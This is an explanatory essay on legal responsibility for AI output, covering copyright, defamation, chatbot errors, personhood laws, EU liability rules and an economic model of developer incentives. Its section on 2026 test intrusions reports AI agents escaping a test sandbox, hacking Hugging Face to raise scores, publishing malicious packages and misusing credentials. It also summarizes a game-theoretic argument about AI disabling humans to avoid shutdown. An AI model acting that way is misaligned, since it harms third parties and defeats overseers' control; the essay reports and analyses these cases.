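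When Tesla presented its Cybercab in October 2024, Elon Musk displayed an AI-generated image for 11 seconds while talking about *Blade Runner*. Alcon Entertainment, which owns the rights to *Blade Runner 2049*, sued. Reason (2026) reports that a federal judge allowed the copyright case against Musk and Tesla to continue. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the claim covers both showing the image and copying a still from the film, or the whole film, to generate it. The court has not decided whether either act infringed copyright, and it will not need to determine whether the image had an author, or who that was, to do so.

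Tesla was a user here, but copyright owners are also suing developers. In December 2025 a New York judge let claims over ChatGPT's output proceed against OpenAI, as Barry Sookman explains in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. American law distinguishes a direct infringer, who makes or displays the copy, from someone liable for helping. Developers want the user to count as the direct infringer, because the owner would then have to prove that the developer did more than supply a tool. Proving that became harder in March 2026, when the Supreme Court limited the liability of internet service providers for their customers' copying. Relying on that decision, Midjourney has asked a California court to narrow the film studios' case against it. The studios answer that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s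 Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that if anyone was responsible for the output, it was the user who had asked for it. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the model that memorised the lyrics. The court also held that the memorised lyrics inside the model were themselves copies. The judgment was open to appeal when the court gave it.

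Under the Munich reasoning, the result could be different if the user contributes more. Someone who pastes in half a song and works round the model's refusals to get the rest plays a much larger part in the copying. In principle, the same facts should matter to authorship. The more a prompt determines the output, the stronger the user's claim to own it and the stronger the case for holding the user liable for it. The law does not apply this principle consistently. In the United States, someone who types one short prompt and publishes the result probably has no copyright in it, but may be liable if it turns out to copy a film.

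That risk is hard for users to manage because they cannot see what the model has memorised. Some developers reduce it by contract. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers of its AI assistants against copyright claims if they use its safety filters. Individuals with a free account usually get no such promise. In the British consultation, many respondents wanted both users and developers to be liable, but preferred that developers bear most of the burden.

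### False statements

Defamation law raises the same question about who is responsible for the output. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, wrote on the social network X that Campact, a German campaigning organisation, was funded by taxpayers. Campact says it is funded by donations. In September the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim. The court treated the post, which appeared on Grok's account run by xAI, as xAI's statement. The order was preliminary, which means the court could issue it quickly without a full trial and xAI could contest it.

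An American court had reached a very different result four months earlier. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost. The judge found that, given the warnings about errors, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. The judge also found that OpenAI had not been negligent and that Walters had suffered no harm. The journalist had quickly realised that the story was false and never published it.

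Grok's statement in the Hamburg case was public, while ChatGPT's in the Georgia case went to one sceptical person. Campact sought an injunction, which German courts can grant without proof of carelessness, whereas Walters sought damages and had to prove fault. Neither court relied on the idea that the chatbot was the speaker. The Hamburg court attributed the words to xAI, and the Georgia court asked whether OpenAI had been careless.

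A user who repeats a chatbot's false statement can be liable as well. If the journalist had published the story, Walters would have had a much better claim against him. Saying that the software wrote it would have been a poor defence, because checking facts is part of a journalist's job.

### Why scientific journals refuse AI authors

In science, an author's responsibilities matter as much as the author's rights. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a few researchers listed it as a co-author of their papers. In February 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, concluded that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. They also cannot declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement.

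The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, took the same position. It requires an author to meet four conditions:

1. Contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. Help to write the paper or revise it critically.
3. Approve the final version.
4. Agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

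An AI system might well meet the first two criteria for authorship, but the fourth, accountability for the work, rules it out. If a reader suspects that a trial's results are wrong, somebody has to find the original data, answer questions and, if necessary, retract the paper. A scientist who fails to do this can lose a job or a reputation. A chatbot could generate answers to the reader's questions, but no journal or university can penalize it, and the company may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone asks. Researchers may still use AI, but journals generally expect them to disclose it and take responsibility for whatever it wrote.

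These rules are harder to apply when an AI system supplies the central idea. Suppose three computer scientists publish a faster algorithm for a well-known problem. They state in the paper that an AI model generated the main ideas and that they only checked, simplified and clarified the proof.

The medical editors' four conditions don't govern computer science, but they are still a useful test. The three scientists clearly satisfy the last three, since they wrote the paper, put their names to it and can defend the proof, which they checked. They may not satisfy the first, because they did not conceive the main ideas and verifying a proof is not "analysis" of data in the usual sense. On a strict reading the paper has no eligible author, since the humans did not contribute enough and the software cannot be accountable. That outcome would help nobody, because other researchers need to know that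 the algorithm works and whom to ask if it doesn't, and these authors can help with both.

The rule against AI authors survives the test, but mainly as a rule about who vouches for a result. Readers learn little from it about who had the idea. These authors supply that information in a separate sentence, but readers who skip it and hiring committees that count papers will give them too much credit. A less scrupulous team could omit the sentence and take the credit, and readers would be unlikely to notice.

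The same candour would be more damaging in patent law. If an American applicant wrote that software had generated the main ideas, a competitor could use that statement as good evidence that no human had conceived the invention. Copyright would hardly be affected, because it covers the wording of the paper and doesn't stop anyone from using the algorithm.

Accountability is useful in this example because three specialists understand the proof. If AI systems produce results faster than specialists can read them, some people will sign papers they have not properly checked, like a driver who is supposed to supervise software but has stopped watching the road.

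### Who gains when output has no author

The developer loses least when nobody owns the output, because it sells access to the model and customers keep paying whether or not they own what they get. Its main loss is that it cannot object as the owner if a rival trains a competing model on text that the developer's customers have published. It may be able to enforce its terms of service, but only against people who agreed to them.

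Deployers have more to lose. If a games studio fills its game with AI-generated characters, an American competitor may be able to lawfully copy the unedited pictures. The studio still owns the code and dialogue that its staff wrote, and any pictures that its artists substantially reworked. It therefore has a reason to use people for whatever it most needs to keep exclusive, such as the main character, and AI for background art. This gives human artists some protection, but only for work that a client wants to own, which may not include a picture that a shop needs for one advert.

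Most individual users lose little. They can still print, post or sell the picture, but they can't stop others from doing the same. People like Allen, who spend weeks on an image and want to license it, lose more.

The public gains material that is free to use, but often cannot tell that it is free. American disclaimers appear in registration records, which few people consult, and most works are never registered. Britain does not require anyone to label AI-generated content. A teacher who finds a picture online cannot reliably tell whether software generated all of it or whether a human drew the face and owns that part. If she wrongly assumes the picture is free and copies it, she infringes, so she will probably treat it as protected and not use it.

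## Whether the AI system itself can be made to answer

When software drives a car or makes a picture, the law nearly always assigns the legal consequences to a human or a company. A more radical choice would be to let victims sue the AI system itself or let the state punish it. No country does this, but companies have tried to blame their software, and some scholars want the law to place duties directly on AI systems. The question became urgent in 2026, when AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions) broke into computers that nobody had told them to attack.

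### Two chatbots that gave wrong answers

In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to another page of the site, passengers could not claim it after the trip. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

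Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal responded that this made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v Air Canada*). It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

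According to the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024), the tribunal interpreted a vaguer defence by Air Canada as a claim that its chatbot was a person, though people often retell the case as if the airline had made that claim itself. An employee represented Air Canada, and apparently nobody gave evidence about who had designed or programmed the chatbot. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, according to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*.

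Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, recounts how a man named Liang used a Chinese chatbot in June 2025 to look up universities for a sibling's college application. The chatbot described a campus that did not exist and insisted it was real when he objected. It then offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

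Liang did sue there, for nearly 10,000 yuan, and lost in January 2026. The court held that an AI system "does not possess civil subject status", as the news site Sixth Tone reports, so it could not make a binding promise itself. Nor had it made one on the company's behalf, because the company had never authorised it to do so. On the false information, CADE's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors* explains that the court treated the chatbot's output as a service, not a product. Liang therefore had to prove that the developer was at fault and that he had suffered actual damage, and he proved neither. Nobody appealed, and the judgment is final, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

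Neither decision treats the chatbot as a legal actor, yet Moffatt won and Liang lost. Moffatt had spent money because of the wrong answer, and the airline had not shown that it took care. Liang had spent nothing. If he had rented a flat near the nonexistent campus, he could have claimed for that loss, but he would still have had to prove carelessness. The Hangzhou court did not want to relax that requirement and warned that strict liability could hinder innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*.

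### California's ban on blaming the software

California has removed the defence that the tribunal thought Air Canada was making. LegiScan's *CA AB316* records that Assembly Bill 316 passed its final vote in the Assembly by 78 to 0. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. A narrower rule in Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, passed in 2024, prevents a business that breaks certain consumer protection laws from arguing in its defence that generative AI made the statement or performed the act.

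The California law does not create a new claim, so the plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong. Nor does it determine whether the developer, the deployer or the user is liable. The defendant may still present any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files while tidying a company's server. The company can argue that the disk had already failed, that the customer was careless to keep no copies, or that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, but it can't escape liability by arguing that the agent made the decision.

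That last argument is close to the one the law forbids. A lawyer could present "nobody told it to do this, and it had never done anything like it" as evidence of either autonomy or unforeseeability, and judges will have to decide which it is. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition may matter more over time, because each published incident makes the next one easier to foresee.

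### Laws against AI personhood

Some states have declared that an AI system cannot be a legal person. Idaho's 2022 statute forbids granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's 2024 statute bars courts and other government bodies from granting personhood to, or recognising it in, a similar list of things, including bodies of water, plants and the weather.

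These laws change little for now, since no American court was about to treat an AI system as a person. They mainly restrict future judges and officials. They do not specify who pays when an AI system causes harm, so a victim in Idaho has the same claims against the same companies as before.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from personhood, marriage, owning property and managing companies. The owner or user would be responsible for harm that an AI system causes, and the developer would be liable if a defect caused it. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself reduce anyone's liability. The bill went to a House committee and will lapse if it has not passed by the end of 2026. A similar Missouri bill, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, failed in 2025.

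The clause about alignment is sensible, because otherwise a label could become an easy defence. Making the owner or user responsible first is harder to justify, because a small business that rents an AI agent cannot retrain it, just as a private owner cannot retrain a self-driving car.

A ban on personhood may also fail to cover the most practical way of giving software legal powers. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued for about a decade that some American company laws would allow a limited liability company to operate with no remaining members, under an operating agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions. The company, not the program, would be the legal person, and it could own property and sign contracts. Neither Idaho's statute nor Utah's clearly forbids this arrangement. Courts have not tested the idea, and many lawyers doubt that it would work.

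### How the European Union divides responsibility

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots should eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission never proposed it. In 2020 the Parliament decided that AI systems did not need legal personality.

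The Commission tried instead to make companies easier to sue. Its AI liability directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could often have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. EU governments could not agree on the directive, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

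A new product liability directive fills part of the gap. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer is strictly liable for defects, including those that arise later from updates or learning under its control. If a company refuses to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

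These presumptions would help the pedestrian who could not afford experts to examine a robotaxi's code. They would not have helped Moffatt, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not money lost through bad advice. Only individuals can claim, so a company could not claim if an AI agent broke into its servers.

The EU's AI Act gives companies duties that apply before anyone suffers harm, and gives none to the AI system itself. The provider is the developer that puts a system or model on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses a system in its work. If a hospital buys a high-risk diagnostic system, the provider must manage its risks, test its accuracy and design it so that a human can oversee it. The hospital must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system and watch for problems. Providers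 of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

### The objection that an AI person would have no money

In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accept that the law can make almost anything a legal person, as it does with companies. They object to doing so for AI because a legal person that nobody can effectively sue would let the people behind it escape their obligations.

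They compare it with the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that propped up the price of tin and collapsed in 1985 with huge debts. English courts held that the council was a separate legal person, so its creditors could not recover from the member governments. Making an AI system a legal person could shield its developer in the same way. Suppose a firm registers its agent as a person, gives it a bank account containing $10,000 and rents it out. The agent wrecks a hospital's computer system, causing $2 million of damage. If the agent alone is liable, the hospital can recover only the $10,000.

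Supporters of personhood answer that the law could make funding a condition of the status. Before starting work, the agent might need $5 million of insurance, or capital that its developer pays in and cannot withdraw. The hospital would then get its money, and it would have a single defendant to sue, which is useful if the developer, the deployer and three suppliers all blame one another.

Requiring an AI person to have insurance or capital answers the most serious part of the objection, but it also removes most of the reason for creating one. A company has to supply the premium or capital, and lawmakers could simply require that company to insure its agent. Britain's motor insurers must pay the victims of automated cars, even though the cars are not legal persons. If the insurance limit is too low to cover the harm, the victim needs to be able to sue the developer for the rest. Making the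 AI a legal person would be harmless if the developer also remained liable, but it would then have little effect.

### Punishing software

Compensation needs only money. Punishment is supposed to change behaviour, and it is much less clear that it would change software's.

A fine, like a traffic ticket for driving software, gives an AI agent no reason to behave differently unless its training has led it to avoid losing money. A prison sentence has no obvious equivalent, since as far as anyone knows a suspended program does not wait or suffer, and its developer may be running a thousand other copies. Courts could order the developer to retrain or delete the model, which could well stop the bad behaviour. But the order would be addressed to the developer, who controls the model, and would resemble a product recall more than a punishment.

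Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors avoid this problem in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They propose that the law place duties on AI agents without giving them rights or making them persons. An agent would have to refuse to commit a crime, for example, even if its user ordered it to. Developers would have to build agents that follow the law, and might have to demonstrate this before deploying them in sensitive settings such as government. The proposal does not rely on agents obeying out of fear. O'Keefe and his co-authors worry that a perfectly obedient agent would make an ideal accomplice, whereas a human employee might refuse an illegal order or report it.

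The Texas rule on driving software already works somewhat like this, since the duty falls on the system but somebody else answers for a breach. Unlike regulating developers, this approach would not require lawmakers to write a new rulebook for software, because the agent would take on a large body of existing law. But much of this law depends on what a person knew or intended, so a court would need a way to decide what an AI agent "knew". The agent's written reasoning is useful evidence but may not reflect what produced its behaviour. The agent would also have to apply vague rules to unfamiliar facts, which human lawyers often get wrong.

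In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that future AI systems with goals of their own should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, because this would make people safer. They use game theory to argue that people can switch off or retrain a system without rights whenever they like, so it has a reason to disable them first, and they have a reason to act before it does.

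Suppose, for illustration, that leaving each other alone is worth 3 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and if both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other side does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0, so both attack and each gets 1. But if they can trade and make enforceable contracts, peace might be worth 6 to each, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. An AI system with property would also have something a court could take away.

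Trade does not remove the danger in this example, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Peace therefore depends on each side trusting the other. Peace also fails if an AI system becomes so capable that it would gain more by taking everything than by trading, or if people have little to offer it. Salib and Goldstein's argument is about systems with fairly stable goals, so it is not a reason to grant rights to a chatbot or a driving system without such goals.

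### The test intrusions of 2026

All of this was fairly theoretical until July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk hacking. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to a lawsuit, about 700 agents took part to get data that would improve their test scores. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it.

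Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three more intrusions, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its Claude models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing firm.

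No human intended any of these intrusions. Imagining that a person had done the same in each case is one way to see how differently the law might treat them.

| Agents | What they did | If a person had done it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | Escaped through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face | Probably a deliberate crime |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised in all four runs that the target was real, and carried on | Probably deliberate, with a weak excuse that the target might be part of the exercise |
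| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package after concluding that the internet around it was simulated | Perhaps a careless mistake |
| An unreleased Claude model | Broke into a company's application, then stopped on concluding that it was real | A mistake, corrected late |

Mythos 5 is the most awkward case for anyone who wants AI agents to obey the law. The model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that its surroundings were fake, partly because the systems showed the year 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company whose credentials the model took and used. An agent can know the right rule and still break it because it has the facts wrong, so a legal duty to obey hacking law would not have helped unless it included a duty to check those facts.

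In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and wrote that it was making fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In September, after a closer review, it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The two explanations are compatible, since either a better sealed test or a more cautious model would have prevented the harm. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organisation.

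### Whose act was it?

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. It is hard to apply here because, in effect, no one counts as the hacker. The agents did roughly what the act forbids, but the state cannot prosecute them because they are not legal persons. A company is a legal person, but its criminal intent normally comes from its employees, and none of them meant to break in.

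The federal appeals court that covers California ruled that an AI agent cannot violate hacking law but the person behind it might, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). That ruling is easy to apply when someone tells an agent to break in, but much harder when nobody did. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden. Prosecutors had filed no charges by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Mills adds that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to "AI agent operators", which would make a company answerable when no person told the agent to break in.

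Britain may have a similar gap. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to carelessly or recklessly release a system that can do real harm online. Because the prohibited act would be the release, no one would have to decide what the software intended.

Civil law can already take that approach. A victim could argue that OpenAI was negligent to run models with strong hacking abilities, without their usual safeguards, in an environment that could not contain them. Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker* argues that negligence fits better than the hacking statute for this reason. The victim might not need to understand the models. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), compares the situation to an automated car running a red light, where a court can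 infer fault from what happened. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would go beyond negligence and apply the strict liability that American courts already impose on ultrahazardous activities such as blasting with explosives.

The answer also depends on who ran the test. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model had been given internet access deliberately. If the legal wrong is careless testing, the institute is a more natural defendant than Anthropic, though a victim could still blame Anthropic for how the model behaved.

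### What regulators and campaigners have done

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told CNN that he did not want to sue OpenAI, although he thought companies should be accountable for such incidents. On 29 September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), did sue. It asked a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, but did not ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

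In its suit against OpenAI, LASST relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST cites Assembly Bill 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents carried out the breach by themselves.

The suit has two weak points. The hacking law requires knowledge, and OpenAI may still be able to argue that it did not know, since that is a different defence from saying the AI acted autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 also applies only when the AI allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not the plaintiff, LASST. LASST argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack, but a court may not accept that as harm caused by the AI.

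California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, chose claims that don't depend on OpenAI having known about the attack or on an AI being the culprit. In a suit filed on 16 November, the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading people about how safely it tests its models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers throughout to "OpenAI's attack" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies". It blames the company's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which it says made the attack foreseeable. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

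California wants a court order to make OpenAI's testing safer, the return of wrongful gains, and fines of $2,500 per violation, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI only $200,000. The fines could be far larger if the court counted every user OpenAI misled, but the testing order would probably matter more. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer faces. A separate complaint by four advocacy groups, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX.

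In the EU, the question is whether the AI Act applies to the tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding their voluntary answers insufficient. The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. On 4 December it was still "assessing the replies", according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

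The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this covers both companies. But the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that they meant to test in a simulation, which the definition of real-world testing excludes, and the Commission can reply that Hugging Face's servers were real. Companies must also assess their models' risks once the models are on sale, so the Commission might avoid the argument by treating the intrusions as evidence that they did this badly.

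Investigators in both places depend on what the companies tell them. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face attack shows the need for stronger duties to share information. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed until Anthropic told them. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted documents.

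## How each designation changes the incentive to align AI systems

Making a driving system stop reliably at red lights takes engineers, test miles and computing power. A developer that cares only about profit will pay for these as long as each extra dollar saves it more than a dollar in damages, fines and lost business. Who legally counts as the driver can change how much it saves. A simple model of the kind economists use to study accidents gives a rough estimate of this effect.

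### A model of spending on safety

Suppose a developer spends x dollars on making its system behave more safely. The chance that the system causes harm is p(x), which falls as spending rises, and the harm would cost H dollars. The developer expects to bear a share s of the harm, so it chooses x to minimise its total cost:

x + s·p(x)·H

The share depends on more than the percentage of blame a court assigns. If victims can prove their claims in only one crash out of five, a developer that pays those victims in full has a share of 0.2. Losing customers after a crash raises the share, because it also costs the developer money.

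To get numbers, assume that p(x) = p₀e^(−kx), where p₀ is the chance of harm with no safety spending and k measures how much safety a dollar buys. The developer stops when the last dollar saves it exactly one dollar, which happens at:

x = ln(k·s·p₀·H)/k

If this is negative, the developer spends nothing. Suppose the expected harm with no spending, p₀H, is $1 million and k is 1 per $100,000, so each $100,000 spent removes about 63% of the remaining risk.

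| Developer's share | Spending on safety | Expected harm that remains | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $230,000 | $100,000 | $330,000 |
| 0.5 | $161,000 | $200,000 | $361,000 |
| 0.2 | $69,000 | $500,000 | $569,000 |
| 0.1 | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

Halving the developer's share doubles the harm that remains, but the total cost to society rises slowly at first. Cutting the share from 1 to 0.5 adds only $31,000, because the developer also spends less, while cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds $431,000. The law can therefore get the developer's share quite wrong without adding much to that cost, provided the share isn't tiny.

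Making the developer pay too much is also less costly than making it pay too little. With a share of 5, it would spend $391,000 and leave $20,000 of expected harm. That total is $81,000 above the minimum, compared with $239,000 above it for a share of 0.2. But this comparison understates the cost of heavy penalties because it ignores the possibility that the developer withdraws a useful product.

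Fleet size also matters because one software fix covers every car. If the expected harm were $100 million and the cost of the fix were unchanged, a developer with a share of only 0.1 would spend $461,000. A share too small to give a start-up a reason to act may be enough for a company with thousands of cars.

### Where each designation puts the cost

The next table covers only the traffic penalties and similar sanctions that follow from a designation. It leaves out compensation for injured people, which adds to the developer's share in every row.

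| Designation | Developer's share | Deployer's share | User's share | Can whoever pays change the software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software named, nobody cited | None | None | None | Nobody pays |
| Software named, company cited | Full if it is the cited company, otherwise none | Usually full | None in a robotaxi | Only if the cited company is the developer |
| Company named | Full if it is the named company | Full for its own failures | None while the software drives | Usually |
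| Human kept as driver | None | None, unless it pays its drivers' fines | Full | No |
| Role left empty | None | None | None | Nobody pays |

A law that names the software as the driver but gives police nobody to cite has the same effect on penalties as a law that names no driver. An officer in Florida today, like one in California before July 2026, would struggle to find anyone to fine when a robotaxi runs a red light. Naming the software may still help an injured person in Florida, who can point to a duty to stop that the software breached.

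If a statute names the software as the driver and also specifies which company gets the ticket, the ticketing rule creates nearly all of the incentive to align the software. In Texas, the cited robotaxi company can correct the fault only if it also wrote the software, and the owner of a private driverless car cannot correct it at all.

Britain's authorised self-driving entity does better by this measure because its legal duties concern how the vehicle drives. The entity does not have to be the developer, but a company that cannot change the software would find it hard to keep passing the self-driving test.

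If a human remains the legal driver, the developer pays whatever share of the harm product liability assigns to it. The jury in the Benavides case put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla. In the example above, a developer that expected to pay a third of the harm would spend about $120,000 and leave $300,000 of expected harm. Punitive damages raised Tesla's total to almost twice the victims' losses, but few crashes involving driver assistance lead to such an award.

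The same problem arises with AI agents in offices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a human supervisor who approves an agent's final step can be liable, while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not. It applies the economist Steven Shavell's principle that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that bears none of the cost will take too little care.

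With compensation alone, it is difficult to make every company that could prevent an accident pay the full amount of the harm. A fleet operator can keep its sensors clean, and the developer can improve the software, but if they split a victim's compensation equally, each pays only half. Fines do not have this limit, because the state can charge both companies the full amount.

### What contracts do to the developer's share

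Suppose the law puts the whole cost on the developer, but the developer's contract makes the fleet operator repay 80%. An operator that knows how often the software crashes will pay less for it. If the price falls by as much as the operator expects to repay, the developer still bears the whole cost and spends $230,000, rather than the $69,000 it would spend if it bore only 20%.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes this kind of bargaining mathematically. One developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. In the basic version, only the firms pay for the chatbot's bad advice, as Air Canada did. The developer still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

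If a regulator moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the developer, safety spending and profits stay the same because the developer raises its fees. Liability beyond what the agencies already faced encourages safety spending by making accidents more expensive, but also discourages it by making the business less profitable. The first effect is larger when safety work can prevent most of the cost.

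The developer may still invest less than would be best for the industry, because each agency bargains for some of the value that the safety work creates. When the agencies pay a flat subscription, the developer keeps a fraction of that value equal to its bargaining power. A developer that keeps half is in much the same position as one with a share of 0.5. The agencies might all gain from jointly paying for a safer model, but each negotiates separately.

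Tsoy considers a minimum safety standard and subsidies as remedies, and finds that an overly strict standard could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that every firm can judge the model's safety and negotiate over its price. Two large companies might come close to meeting that assumption, but a family in Texas buying a self-driving car would not, so the choice of who gets the ticket matters more for the family than for a fleet operator.

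Pedestrians are not party to any of these contracts. The companies can bargain over who pays for a pedestrian's injuries only after the law has made one of them liable.

### Shavell's objection to making manufacturers pay

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) considers a future in which every car drives itself and every accident involves two cars. He concludes that holding manufacturers strictly liable could then leave accident risks unchanged.

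Suppose Ann's car and Ben's car collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the accident costs society $50,000. Without liability, Ann bears only her own loss, so she will pay for a safety feature only if it saves her more than it costs. She won't buy a $1,000 feature that prevents $1,250 of total harm, because it saves her just $625.

If the manufacturers become strictly liable, Ann's manufacturer pays Ben $25,000 and recovers the money by charging Ann a fee for each mile she travels. Ben's manufacturer pays for Ann's loss. Ann therefore still bears $25,000 per accident, through her fees, and still refuses the $1,000 feature. In the spending model, the share stays at 0.5.

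Shavell proposes that manufacturers pay the damages to the state instead. Ann's fees would still reflect Ben's $25,000, but she would get no compensation for her own loss unless she had bought insurance. So she would face the full $50,000 and want the safer car.

Shavell's conclusion depends on buyers knowing how safe each car is and on both sides of an accident suffering similar losses, so it does not carry over to pedestrians. If manufacturers are not liable, Ann bears none of the cost when her car breaks a pedestrian's leg, so making the manufacturer pay can raise the share from 0 to 1. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability may work tolerably well when injurers and victims are different people. His argument is therefore a poor reason to exempt today's robotaxi companies from paying the pedestrians they hit.

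Paying the state also gives Ann and Ben a reason to hide the accident, since together they would save $50,000. Shavell thinks this problem is manageable for automated cars because electronic systems will record their movements, but he adds that the state would have to require those systems to report accidents. Whoever controls the records would then have to be trustworthy.

### Training choices that a court cannot see

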